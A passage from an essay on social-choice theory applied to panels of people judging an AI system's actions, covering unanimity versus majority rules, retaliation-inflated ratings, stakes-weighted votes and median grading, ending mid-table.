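Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out this reasoning for criminal juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Their jury convicts only if every juror votes guilty, just as the veto rule clears an AI's action only if every evaluator approves. So a guilty vote corresponds to an approval, and convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to clearing a bad action.

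### A doubter's reasoning under a veto

Suppose an AI's action is equally likely to be bad or acceptable. Twelve evaluators each form a private impression of it, which is right 70% of the time. They all want to clear acceptable actions and condemn bad ones, and each prefers to clear an action if it is more likely acceptable than bad. A *doubter* is an evaluator with an unfavorable impression.

A doubter's vote changes the outcome only if the other eleven evaluators all approve, so the doubter should decide as if they have. If the others vote honestly, their approvals reflect eleven favorable impressions, against the doubter's one unfavorable impression. Each favorable impression multiplies the odds that the action is acceptable by 7/3, and the doubter's own impression cancels one of them. The remaining ten put the odds at about 4,800 to 1, so the doubter should approve.

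But if every doubter did this, everyone would always approve, and eleven approvals would reveal nothing. A doubter should then trust their own impression and object. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing their own behavior, doubters approve only some of the time. Let *s* be the probability that a doubter approves. Each evaluator then approves an acceptable action with probability *a* = 0.7 + 0.3*s* and a bad one with probability *b* = 0.3 + 0.7*s*. A doubter is indifferent between approving and objecting when the evidence from eleven approvals exactly cancels their own impression:

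(*a*/*b*)¹¹ = 0.7/0.3.

The solution is *s* ≈ 0.82, so about 82% of doubters approve. A bad action gets all twelve approvals with probability *b*¹², or about 21%.

| Rule and behavior | Chance of clearing a bad action | Chance of clearing an acceptable action | Wrong verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, everyone honest | about 1 in 2 million | 1.4% | 49% |
| Veto, equilibrium | 21% | 52% | 34% |
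| Majority, everyone honest | 12% | 96% | 8% |

Honest voting under a veto hardly ever clears a bad action, but it also condemns nearly every acceptable one. The doubters' approvals therefore reduce the total number of mistakes. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, use a result by McLennan to show that no other strategy does better under this rule if all the evaluators use it. Under majority rule the doubters have no reason to approve, because a doubter's vote decides the outcome only when six others object and five approve, and those votes give no reason to distrust an unfavorable impression.

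The doubters' approvals also make a unanimous verdict less informative. Unanimous approval from twelve evaluators is only 2.5 times as likely for an acceptable action as for a bad one. A single honest approval is already 2.3 times as likely, so the other eleven evaluators add almost no information.

As the group grows, the chance that evaluators will clear a bad action under a veto rule rises toward 23%, while the chance of a mistake under majority rule falls toward zero. Duggan and Martinelli prove that unanimity has the same weakness when evaluators' impressions range from slight unease to near certainty, rather than being simply favorable or unfavorable. In their model, mistakes disappear in large groups under any rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes, except unanimity.

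The 21% depends heavily on how confident the evaluators want to be that an action is acceptable before they clear it. With a 90% threshold, about 49% of doubters would approve, and a bad action would pass about 0.5% of the time, but an acceptable one would pass only 14% of the time.

### Do real voters reason this way?

Feddersen has said the model is "not a claim about how people actually reason", according to Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested it in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. Groups of three or six people had to work out which of two jars the experimenters had chosen, one with 70% red balls and the other with 70% blue. Each participant privately drew one ball and then voted. The figures below are for groups that voted without communicating first. "Doubters" are participants whose ball pointed against the outcome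 that required a set number of votes.

| Group and rule | Doubters predicted to approve | Doubters who approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people, majority | 0% | 6% |
| 6 people, majority | 0% | 21% |
| 3 people, unanimity | 31% | 36% |
| 6 people, unanimity | 65% | 48% |

Under unanimity, many people voted against their own evidence, and more did so in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the error that corresponds to clearing a bad action was less common under unanimity than under majority rule, which contradicts the theory. A few people who stick to their doubts are enough to explain this. In a group of six, the theory predicts that a bad action will pass 19% of the time, but at the voting rates in the experiment, it would pass only about 5% of the time.

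Other groups took a nonbinding straw poll before voting, as a simple form of deliberation. Most participants truthfully revealed which ball they had drawn, and their final votes largely followed the poll.

Jurors in real trials who disagree with the majority often go along with it too. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analyzed questionnaires from 3,497 jurors who had served in felony trials in four American courts. The jurors said what their verdict would have been if they had decided alone, and 351 disagreed with their jury. Of these, 269 had gone along with the majority and 82 had held out, leaving their juries unable to reach a verdict.

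Jurors who privately preferred acquittal were more likely to hold out against a majority that disagreed with them than jurors who privately preferred conviction (35% versus 12.5%). If people judging an AI behave similarly, someone who thinks it did wrong will give in to the majority more easily than someone who wants to defend it.

Not all 269 necessarily voted against their beliefs. Waters and Hans note that some jurors may have reported the view they held before deliberating, in which case the discussion may have persuaded them. Over 40% of those who conformed said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about a quarter of the other jurors. Those who conformed were also less certain of their first vote and more likely to say they had too little time to express their views.

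Having the deciding vote can also push people toward condemnation. In *Pivotal voting*, Davenport and Winet (2022) studied 1,960 criminal juries in Louisiana, which at the time needed ten of twelve votes to convict or acquit. Fewer than 1% of the juries finished with nine votes to convict, while 17% finished with exactly ten. Part of this gap may arise because juries could stop deliberating once they had ten votes, so the courtroom data alone don't show that jurors voted insincerely.

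In laboratory experiments by Davenport and Winet, participants voted on whether to punish someone for selfish behavior. Those who could tip the group into punishing were more likely to vote for it, but those who could tip the group into acquitting showed no such effect. In a further experiment, pivotal voters came to think the target deserved more punishment, so a vote that began as a way to settle the matter may have ended up sincere. Davenport and Winet attribute the effect to a dislike of leaving the group undecided. The effect may not arise with a veto, which always produces a verdict, but it could matter if a building needed a certain number of votes to condemn an action and left the case open otherwise.

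### Retrials and discussion

Feddersen and Pesendorfer assume that jurors cannot talk to each other and that the jury always reaches a verdict. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) relaxes each assumption in turn and finds general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. Under those conditions, unanimity leads to fewer mistakes than any other voting rule.

Allowing mistrials removes much of an evaluator's temptation to approve an action they think was wrong. Suppose an action is cleared only if all twelve evaluators approve and condemned only if all twelve object, and a new panel hears any split case. A doubter's vote then matters only if the other eleven all approve or all object, and in either situation voting against them prevents a verdict that is probably right. The other eleven are more than twice as likely to all object as to all approve, because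 the doubter's own impression suggests that the action is bad. So if a new hearing is equally unwelcome in both situations, the doubter should object. This reasoning doesn't apply to the veto rule, under which a single objection condemns the action and there is no second panel.

Communication works more directly. If a straw poll shows the twelve evaluators that seven of them have unfavorable impressions and five have favorable ones, they all have the same evidence and want the same verdict. Duggan and Martinelli point out that a single poll may not be enough when impressions vary in strength, because raising a hand doesn't tell the others how sure someone is.

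In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) let participants exchange messages before voting. Without discussion, the three voting rules (simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity) gave significantly different results. Discussion made the results much more alike and improved decisions under all three rules, because people usually shared their private information truthfully. This held even in some groups whose members had conflicting interests.

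In theory, though, conflicting interests can make discussion less honest. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) shows that when people don't know each other's biases, majority rule encourages them to share more information than unanimity does. For example, a resident who cares about little besides lower bills might lie about how cold the bedroom was to persuade a doubtful neighbor to approve.

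### When there is no hidden fact

All of this assumes that the action was bad or acceptable before anyone voted. The proof that honesty is best under a quota rule relied instead on evaluators learning nothing about the action from each other's votes. That assumption is much easier to defend if verdicts define misbehavior. The 21% figure would then be meaningless, because any action that all twelve evaluators approve is acceptable by definition.

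A doubter also has less reason to defer. Suppose a resident with a newborn thinks it was wrong to let the bedroom get so cold, and the other eight residents approve. Their approvals show that they judge the matter differently, perhaps because they have no newborn, but not that the parent is mistaken. Approving out of deference would remove the objection that a veto is supposed to protect.

The jury model still applies to the factual parts of a judgment. If the parent objects because they believe the temperature fell to 12 degrees, and eight neighbors with the same heating noticed nothing unusual, the thermometer may be faulty. The model also applies if the evaluators are trying to describe a shared standard. If they are asked "Would most people here find this acceptable?", the parent could be wrong, and eight approvals are good evidence about the answer. The parent has much less reason to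 defer if the question is "Was this acceptable to you?"

### Approving out of self-interest or fear

Other evaluators approve because they want the outcome, even if they think the action was wrong. In the cold-night example, three residents called the AI's action bad and six called it acceptable. If two of those six privately thought it was unfair to the others, honest votes would have produced five objections and a verdict of "bad" under majority rule. But if they approve to keep their bills low, the majority clears the AI, six votes to three. Under a veto, their approvals would make no difference, because the residents who suffered could object themselves.

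Victims who aren't among the evaluators can't vote against the action that harmed them. Suppose the nine residents of a building evaluate an AI that saves them all money by running noisy equipment at night next to another building. Five of them think this is wrong, but each has an independent 50% chance of approving anyway. If every resident has a veto, the AI is cleared only when all five approve, which happens about 3% of the time. Under majority rule, the AI needs only one of the five to approve, because the other four residents already do, so it is cleared about 97% of the time.

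People may also approve because they fear losing a product they like. In February 2023, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika removed erotic role-play, in the same month that Italy's data protection authority took action against the chatbot. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that users reacted to the change as if they had lost a relationship. Someone who has been through this may hesitate to report a harmful reply, especially if the developer tends to respond to complaints by restricting a whole topic. The study did not test whether users hid complaints for this reason, so it is unclear how common this is.

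Fear of retaliation creates a different problem under a veto. If several residents think an action was wrong, one objection is enough, and each would prefer somebody else to make it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this as the *volunteer's dilemma* in 1985. Suppose *k* residents want the action condemned, and objecting costs each of them a fraction *c* of what they would gain from a "bad" verdict. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, the chance that nobody objects is

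*c*^(*k*/(*k* − 1)).

If *c* is a quarter, the chance that nobody objects is 6% with two residents who think the action is wrong and 21% with eight. So an action that more people think is wrong can be *less* likely to attract an objection. The formula assumes that residents can't agree on who will speak up and that they all face the same risk of retaliation, although a tenant whose lease is about to expire has more to fear than one who is leaving anyway.

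### How retaliation inflates ratings

Online marketplaces give some idea of how much fear distorts verdicts. For years, eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, and either could wait to see the other's rating first, so a buyer who complained could expect a complaint in return. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2008) studied about 51,000 rare-coin auctions. They found that more than 99% of the ratings were positive, but estimated that about a fifth of buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied.

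Many of these buyers left no rating, so the gap doesn't show how many gave false praise. But silence can have the same effect. If a missing verdict counts as approval in the building, a frightened resident can help clear an action without lying.

In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) found that buyers became more satisfied afterward, especially with sellers who had previously had poor ratings. Bad sellers didn't leave the site in greater numbers, so the most likely explanation is that they behaved better once buyers could safely complain.

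*A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb, Where Every Stay Is Above Average* (Zervas, Proserpio and Byers) found that nearly 95% of Airbnb properties had an average rating of 4.5 or 5 stars. Airbnb tried a different remedy in a 2014 experiment, hiding each review until both the guest and the host had submitted theirs. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports that this reduced retaliation and led people to write more reviews. Ratings fell, but the share of guests' reviews with five stars dropped by less than two percentage points.

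So fear of a bad review in return explains only a small part of Airbnb's high ratings. Kindness may explain some of the rest. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that people in an online labor market give high ratings partly because they don't want to harm the person they are rating. An evaluator who knows that the building's technician could lose a job over a "bad" verdict may feel the same pressure.

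These remedies stop people from retaliating against a bad rating with one of their own. But a landlord can retaliate in other ways, such as refusing to renew a lease, and a tenant can't move as easily as a guest can book another room. Fear could therefore distort tenants' verdicts much more than it distorts Airbnb reviews. Hiding the verdicts until everyone has voted wouldn't help if the landlord could still find out who objected.

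### When everyone approves

If a landlord can frighten or bribe all the residents, the AI will receive nine approvals whatever it did. In *When Consensus Acquits*, the political scientist Torun Dewan studies the same problem in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried capital cases. If all its judges voted to convict, the defendant went free. Dewan argues that this rule made sense if a ruler might have controlled the court, because controlled judges all vote the same way, while independent judges usually disagree at least a little.

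In Dewan's model, the judges are usually independent, but there is a small probability that someone has captured them, in which case they all vote to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The same calculation applies to nine residents whose landlord may have pressured them to approve. Suppose each independent resident is right 70% of the time. The table shows how many times more likely each result is if the action was acceptable than if it was bad.

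| Approvals out of 9 | No chance of capture | 1% chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 13 |
| 7 | 69 | 69 |
| 8 | 377 | 377 |
| 9 | 2,050 | 5 |

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the landlord controls all nine residents' verdicts. Nine approvals are then weaker evidence that the action was acceptable than six, because a single objection rules out control of everyone. Independent residents would rarely all approve even an acceptable action, so a unanimous result makes it much more likely that the landlord controlled them.

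Unanimity is less suspicious when an action is easy to judge. If each resident were right 95% of the time, nine approvals would be 63 times as likely for an acceptable action as for a bad one, even with a 1% chance of capture.

A rule that rejects unanimous approval gives evaluators a reason to lie. Suppose eight approvals clear the AI but nine don't. If eight residents have approved, a ninth who thinks the AI did nothing wrong must object to get it cleared. Dewan argues that this is harmless in a court whose judges vote aloud in turn, since the last judge can see whether a dissent is needed. In a secret ballot, nobody knows whether to cast the false objection, so the rule can reject an action that everyone honestly approves.

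The landlord could also tell one resident to object for show. Dewan's rule deters capture only if staging a dissent costs more than the verdict is worth. That may be true for judges, since a convincing dissent is hard to arrange and the other side could try to buy another vote. It is less likely for online ratings, where someone with a hundred fake accounts can have one object for free.

The Sanhedrin distrusted only unanimous convictions. Dewan attributes this to the pressure rulers usually put on courts to convict. By the same logic, only unanimous approvals should be suspect in a building where the main concern is pressure from the AI's operator.

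Giving each evaluator a veto also rules out distrusting unanimous approval, because the AI could then never be cleared. Under majority rule, five to eight approvals could clear the AI, and nine could trigger an investigation.

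## Why does weighting verdicts by stakes reward exaggeration?

In the heating case, majority rule clears the AI even when nobody bribes or frightens the evaluators. Six evaluators approve and gain 2 each, while three object and lose 8 each, so the stakes-weighted rule condemns the action by 24 to 12.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey base their case for weighting votes by stakes partly on equal respect. Giving each person one vote is often defended as giving everyone's interests equal consideration, which it does when stakes are roughly equal, as in a national election, but not when some people have far more to lose than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also appeal to autonomy. Nobody else gets a vote on what a person thinks or where they live, because only that person has a stake in it. By extension, a resident whose bedroom gets dangerously cold should have more say over the heating than a neighbor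 who saves a little money.

According to a theorem, if weights equal stakes and everyone votes for their own interests, the option that does more good wins. The theorem also allows a loss to count for more when it falls on someone who is already badly off. In that case, a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, is applied to each person's well-being before the stake is measured. A resident whose well-being falls from 16 to 9 then has a weight of 1 (4 minus 3), and so does a resident whose well-being rises from 100 to 121 (11 minus 10). A loss of 7 to the first resident therefore counts as much as a gain of 21 to the second.

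### From weighted votes to majority rule

The theorem assumes the weights are correct. Suppose instead that each resident enters a verdict and a stake of up to 10 on the building's form, and nobody checks the stakes.

If one approver claims 10 instead of 2, the approvers' total rises from 12 to 20. The objectors still have 24, so the action stays "bad". If two approvers do this, their total rises to 28 and the action becomes "acceptable". The objectors can respond by claiming 10 each, which gives them 30, but then three exaggerating approvers are enough to outweigh them.

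| Approvers who claim 10 | Approvers' total | Verdict if objectors claim 8 each | Verdict if objectors claim 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | bad | bad |
| 1 | 20 | bad | bad |
| 2 | 28 | acceptable | bad |
| 3 | 36 | acceptable | acceptable |
| 6 | 60 | acceptable | acceptable |

A higher claim can only help the side a resident wants to win, so no resident can do better than claiming 10, whatever the others do. If all nine claim 10, the approvers win by 60 to 30. Every verdict then has the same weight, so the stakes-weighted rule becomes majority rule. Changing the maximum makes no difference, and removing it would let whoever writes the largest number decide the verdict.

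Exaggeration doesn't require selfishness. A resident who believes the AI did the right thing has the same reason to claim 10 as one who only wants lower bills. Even someone who wants the verdict to reflect everyone's true stakes may exaggerate if they expect the other side to.

People who report honestly lose the most while others are learning to exaggerate. With honest reports, the three objectors have 67% of the total weight. If all six approvers claim 10 while the objectors stay honest, the objectors' share falls to 29%. If the objectors then claim 10 too, their share rises only to 33%. The rule gives people with the least at stake the most room to exaggerate. An approver can multiply their weight by five, while an objector who truthfully reports 8 can add only a quarter.

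When only some evaluators exaggerate, they can produce a verdict that neither honest weighting nor majority rule would give. Suppose five residents object to an action and four approve, each with a true stake of 4. The action is "bad" by 20 to 16 under honest weighting and by five to four under majority rule. If only the approvers exaggerate, each claiming a stake of 10, they win by 40 to 20.

*Preference Intensity Representation* shows that in large elections, two rules that add up points are strategically equivalent if their extreme ballots are the same apart from scale. A form with stakes from 0 to 10 has the same extremes as a yes-or-no form, so the extra numbers don't help if everyone is strategic. The general result fails for small electorates, but when there are only two possible verdicts, claiming the maximum is a best policy in a group of any size.

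### Why a better formula doesn't help

Changing the building's formula, for example by taking the square root of each claim or ignoring claims far above the average, would not make it strategyproof. With two possible verdicts and no payments, no formula that uses reported strength can be.

If everyone else's reports are fixed, a resident who wants the action condemned would report whatever strength of objection gets it condemned. If an objection of strength 4 would lead to "acceptable" and one of strength 9 would lead to "bad", a resident whose true stake is 4 would report 9. If the formula instead gave "bad" at 4 and "acceptable" at 9, a resident whose true stake is 9 would report 4. The only way to remove this temptation is to give every strength of objection the same effect. The same argument applies to approvals.

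*The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) extends this from one person to a whole group by changing one report at a time. In the heating case, we can replace each resident's honest stake with 1, one resident at a time, while leaving every "bad" or "acceptable" as it was. No single replacement can change the verdict, so the verdict must be the same when all nine stakes are 1. A strategyproof rule can therefore depend on who objects but not on how strongly they object. The only strategyproof rules that also treat everyone alike and don't use chance are the quota rules. *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2013) reaches the same conclusion.

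The result extends beyond stakes. In *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) prove that in a large electorate, any strategyproof voting rule that almost always produces a clear winner must ignore strength of preference. In their example, a voter who would honestly grade two candidates 8 and 7 out of 10 instead grades them 10 and 1 to help the favorite win.

Weighting verdicts by stakes rewards exaggeration because reporting a strong objection requires no more sacrifice than reporting a weak one. A resident who loses 8 and a resident who loses 2 both want the verdict "bad", and neither gives anything up by claiming 10. Payments or a limited number of votes per person would change this. A third possible outcome can also help, because people can then show how much they value a compromise by accepting a smaller chance of their favorite. Kim finds that with three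 or more options, some rules that use strength of preference do better than any rule that ignores it, while still making honesty the best policy on average.

### Rules that use chance

A lottery that gives strong objections a little more influence without letting them settle the verdict also rewards exaggeration. Suppose the residents condemn an action with a probability equal to the objectors' share of the total stakes. With honest reports in the heating case, the probability is 24/36, or 67%. If one approver claims 10 instead of 2, it falls to 24/44, or 55%. That lie on its own would not have changed the verdict under the ordinary stakes-weighted rule, but under the lottery every exaggeration shifts the odds a little toward the exaggerator's side. When everyone claims 10, the probability is one in three, the same as if the residents adopted the verdict of one resident drawn at random.

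The proof also covers rules that decide by lottery, if "the verdict" is replaced with "the probability of a 'bad' verdict". Objectors want this probability to be high, so if a claim of 9 raised it more than a claim of 4, every objector would report at least 9. Schmitz and Tröger show that a strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike can base the probability only on the number of objections, and that the probability can never fall as this number rises. A rule for a building with nine residents would therefore have ten probabilities, one for each count from zero to nine, and none could depend on anyone's stake.

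Some of these lotteries do protect minorities. The building could accept a verdict if at least seven of the nine residents support it and toss a coin otherwise, which would give the three objectors to the cold night an even chance. Schmitz and Tröger find that before people know which side they will be on, such a rule can be better for everyone than majority rule if members of small minorities tend to have more at stake than the people who outvote them. Majority rule is better when strong preferences tend to be shared, as they might be if a broken boiler chilled every bedroom.

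### Using typical stakes to choose the quota

A building can also allow for stakes without asking about them, by choosing a suitable quota. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, give a formula for groups whose members are alike in advance and whose preferences are independent. If objectors typically lose *L* and approvers typically gain *G*, the best quota for *n* people is the smallest number of objections *k* for which

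*k* × *L* > (*n* − *k*) × *G*.

If a typical loss is 8 and a typical gain is 2, two objections out of nine should be enough, because the two objectors lose 16 in total and the other seven residents gain 14. Nobody has a reason to exaggerate, because residents don't enter a number on the form. The drawback is that an objector who loses 1 counts as much as one who loses 15.

Strength can also affect an equal vote through turnout. If the building counts only the forms it receives, and four of the six approvers don't bother to return one, the objectors win by three to two. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that abstention by people with little at stake can bring an equal vote close to the result that proportional weights would give, but they warn that it can also leave important interests underrepresented. In the heating case, the residents who suffer most from the cold may be too ill or too tired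 to fill in the form.

### Rules that are honest only on average

Azrieli and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement than strategyproofness, under which honesty only has to be best on average for an evaluator who expects the others to be honest and knows how likely they are to hold each view. Even under this requirement, a stronger claim can't raise an evaluator's average chance of getting the verdict they want. But it can change the situations in which they get it, and with three or more evaluators, a rule can sometimes make use of this.

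In one example, two people are each equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100 from an action, while a third has less at stake and is equally likely to gain or lose 1. If the rule can only count votes, the best rule gives each person a veto, so the action passes only when all three approve. The average total benefit is then about 2.6. A rule that uses the size of reported gains and losses can raise the average to about 5, because it also passes the action when the first two people report gains of 10 and the third reports a loss of 1.

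The third person might then claim a loss of 100 to block the action. To prevent this, the rule also clears the action when all three people report losses of 100. A false claim of 100 now backfires if the other two really face losses that large, and on average it gains the third person nothing.

I doubt that any building would adopt a rule that clears an action because everyone calls it a catastrophe. The rule also works only if everyone knows the probabilities, and Azrieli and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives depend delicately on them. They show that with only two evaluators, no such rule does better than counting verdicts equally. They also cite a proof by Ehlers and colleagues that a rule that responds smoothly to small changes must ignore the strength of verdicts, even if honesty need only be the best strategy on average.

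### Who sets the weights?

The proof rules out weights that evaluators choose for themselves, but the stakes-weighted rule remains strategyproof if someone else sets the weights before the vote. Residents who are ill or have a newborn could get a weight of 8, and everyone else a weight of 2. The weights could also depend on measured exposure, such as how far each bedroom's temperature falls at night. Either way, residents can't increase their influence by writing a larger number on the form.

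Residents can still try to qualify for a larger weight. One might ask a doctor for a generous note, and another might put the thermometer by an open window. A doctor's note or a temperature reading is at least easier to check than a statement that the cold night was "a 10". Residents may also argue about the categories, such as whether someone who works night shifts and sleeps through the warm afternoon should count as exposed.

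There is no neutral way to settle such arguments. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice, because one must decide which interests count and whether those of the worst-off count for more. The history of weighted voting also gives reason for caution. According to Azrieli's *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"* (2015), rich people's votes counted for more in ancient Rome because they were thought to have more at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that older voting systems excluded people without property partly because only taxpayers seemed to be concerned with political decisions. A landlord could similarly justify weighting residents' verdicts by the rent they pay.

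Even supporters of unequal weights disagree about how to set them. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's approach faces serious objections and defend another criterion, also based on personal autonomy. The choice is less controversial when one measure of stakes is obvious. Azrieli's examples are shareholders, whose votes usually depend on how many shares they own, and a community choosing between two park sites, where people who live near one of the sites have the most to gain or lose.

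The theorem by Brighouse and Fleurbaey also requires a separate set of weights for each pair of options, since a resident with a lot at stake in the night temperature may have almost nothing at stake in how the AI schedules the elevator. They also note that a person's weight can be a poor guide to their power. Someone with one vote who faces three people with two votes each can never change the result, because any two of those three outvote the other two voters combined.

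### How much can fixed weights recover?

*Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) studies groups that choose between two options without payments, when people's preferences are private and independent of each other. Among rules that give people no reason to lie, a weighted majority rule has the highest expected total benefit. Each person's weight depends on how much they gain on average when their preferred option wins, rather than on how much they would gain this time.

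Azrieli derives the formula. Let *b* be the average amount a resident has at stake when they object, and let *a* be the average amount the same resident has at stake when they approve. The best rule condemns the action if

Σ *b* (objectors) > Σ *a* (approvers).

Suppose three of the nine residents are ill. They lose 8 on average when they object to a cold night and gain 2 when they approve. For the six healthy residents, both averages are 2. Two ill residents are then enough to condemn the action, by 16 to 14. If only healthy residents object, it takes five of them, who win by 10 to 8. If the three ill residents object and everyone else approves, as in the original case, the verdict is "bad" by 24 to 12. This is the same verdict that honest stakes-weighting gives, but no one has to report how much they suffered.

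How much weighting by stakes improves on majority rule depends on how unequal the stakes are and how evenly opinion is divided. Azrieli measures a rule's benefit by how much better the chosen option is, on average, than the rejected one. If everyone has the same stake, majority rule loses none of this benefit. Suppose instead that three residents have stakes of 8 and six have stakes of 2, whichever side they take. If each resident independently has an even chance of objecting, Azrieli's formulas imply that majority rule loses about 19% of the benefit of the best weights. If each objects only 10% of the time, the loss is about 0.2%, because most votes are so lopsided that both rules give the same verdict.

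Fixed weights help only if the differences between people are predictable. When the same three residents are ill all winter, the weights can recover the full 19%. But suppose that on any given night, each resident has a one-in-three chance of a stake of 8, perhaps because of a cold or a crying child, and otherwise has a stake of 2. Everyone's average stake is 4, so the best fixed weights are equal, which amounts to majority rule and gives no extra protection to the residents who suffer that night.

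It may then be worth penalizing strong claims to find out how much people care. *Efficient Voting with Penalties* finds that this is worthwhile only when strengths of preference vary widely, and that weights known in advance are good enough when those strengths are fairly similar. Even weights based on averages can reward exaggeration if the averages come from the residents' own unchecked claims. A resident who knows that this winter's reports will determine next winter's weights has a reason to claim 10 every night, even when the verdict is already settled.

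## Do grades invite less exaggeration when the median replaces the average?

The proof that no strategyproof rule can use reported strength covers only verdicts with two outcomes. Grades are different, because someone who gives an action 3 out of 10 may not want the group to give it 0. Conitzer and colleagues note that in some versions of RLHF, people already score several outputs instead of choosing the better of two.

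Suppose five residents grade the AI's night heating from 0 (terrible) to 10 (fine), and the building makes a bigger correction when the collective grade is lower. Their honest grades are 1, 2, 3, 9 and 9, and each resident wants the collective grade to be as close as possible to their honest one.

### How averaging pulls grades to the ends of the scale

The average of the honest grades is 4.8, which is too high for the resident whose honest grade is 3. That resident can lower it to 4.2 by reporting 0. The residents with honest grades of 1 and 2 have the same reason to report 0, and if they do, the average falls to 3.6. The two residents with honest grades of 9 can then raise it to 4.0 by reporting 10. Nobody can now gain by changing their report, because everyone who wants a lower average is already at 0 and everyone who wants a higher one is already at 10. If an action needs an average of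 4.5 to pass, the heating fails because of the exaggeration, although it would have passed with honest grades.

*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) describes this equilibrium for groups of any size. Everyone whose honest grade is below the final average reports the minimum, and everyone above it reports the maximum. Only a person whose honest grade equals the final average may report something in between. If the resident in the middle had an honest grade of 4.5 instead of 3, they would report 2.5, because 0, 0, 2.5, 10 and 10 average 4.5.

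The statistician Francis Galton complained in 1907 that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019, *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*).

People exaggerate partly because they expect others to. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, separate the two motives. In their model, *n* people each know part of the truth, and everyone knows which way each person leans. If someone wants the average to be *k* higher than the truth, the best amount to add to their report is

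*n* × *k* + the total by which they expect the others to understate.

The first term is exaggeration. In a group of five, each report makes up a fifth of the average, so a person who wants to raise the average by 0.5 must add 2.5 to their own report. The second term is counter-exaggeration. If this person expects the others to understate by 4 in total, they must add another 4 to offset it, making 6.5 altogether.

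Rausser and colleagues prove that when grades are averaged, no equilibrium exists unless the scale has limits. Suppose one person wants to raise the average of two grades by 1 and the other wants to lower it by 1. The first grades 2 points too high, the other responds by grading 4 points too low, the first then goes to 6 points too high, and so on.

The ends of the scale stop the escalation, but they also destroy information. If everyone knows that a neighbor always adds 2, they can allow for it in their own reports, and the lie does little damage. But if the neighbor's honest grade is 8 or more, the report is always 10, so nobody can tell an honest 8 from an honest 10. In the model, all the losses come from reports that pile up at the ends.

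### Why the median gives nobody a reason to exaggerate

The median of five grades is the third-highest, which is 3 in the heating example. To see why honesty is the best policy, take one resident and put the other four grades in order. Let *L* be the second-lowest of those four and *H* the second-highest. There are three possibilities:

- If the resident reports less than *L*, the median is *L*.
- If the resident reports more than *H*, the median is *H*.
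- If the resident reports anything from *L* to *H*, the median is that report.

The resident can therefore produce any collective grade from *L* to *H*, but none outside that range. An honest report always produces the grade in that range closest to the resident's own, so no lie can do better. The same proof works for any odd number of evaluators, with *L* and *H* as the two middle grades among the others.

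A resident with an honest grade of 9 faces grades of 1, 2, 3 and 9, so *L* is 2 and *H* is 3. Any report of 3 or more produces a collective grade of 3, so reporting 10 instead of 9 doesn't change the result.

The proof assumes that people want the collective grade to be close to their honest one, which isn't true of the rival heating firm's employee. If one of the residents with an honest grade of 9 were that employee and reported 0 while the others reported honestly, the median would fall from 3 to 2. The average would fall further, from 4.8 to 3.0.

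When a building uses grades only to pass or fail an action, the median is just majority rule. The median of five grades reaches 4.5 exactly when at least three residents give 4.5 or more, so a yes-or-no vote would work as well. The median is more useful when the grade itself matters, for example in deciding how many degrees to raise the temperature.

The median is one of many strategyproof rules. Moulin showed in 1980 how to construct others by adding fixed grades to the real ones and taking the median of the whole set. Renault and Trannoy explain that, with *n* evaluators, using different sets of *n* − 1 fixed grades gives every strategyproof rule that treats evaluators alike, depends only on their preferred grades and never picks a result that everyone would want to change.

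Adding four 0s to the five residents' grades makes the median of all nine equal to the lowest real grade, so a single low grade works like a veto. Adding three 0s and a 10 instead gives the second-lowest real grade, which is like requiring two objections. Fixed grades of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give 4.0, the same result as averaging when everyone exaggerates. Renault and Trannoy show that these two results always match if the fixed grades are evenly spaced. The residents can therefore get the outcomes of averaging without giving anyone a reason to lie.

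### Does it help to drop the extreme grades?

A *trimmed average* discards some of the highest and lowest grades and averages the rest. According to Louis and colleagues, figure skating uses a version that drops one highest and one lowest score, and many people believe that this makes scores hard to manipulate.

Trimming does limit how much one judge can change the result. Suppose five judges would honestly give a skater 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7. If a judge from the skater's country gives 10 instead of 6, the ordinary average rises by 0.8, from 6.2 to 7.0, while the trimmed average rises by only 0.33, from 6.33 to 6.67. But if both judges who would give 6 give 10 instead, trimming discards only one of the inflated scores. The trimmed average then rises by 1.67, to 8.0, slightly more than the 1.6 rise in the ordinary average.

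Louis and colleagues prove that trimming leaves the incentive to exaggerate unless it removes every grade except the median. The table applies their formula to the five residents.

| Rule | Result with honest grades | Result when residents exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
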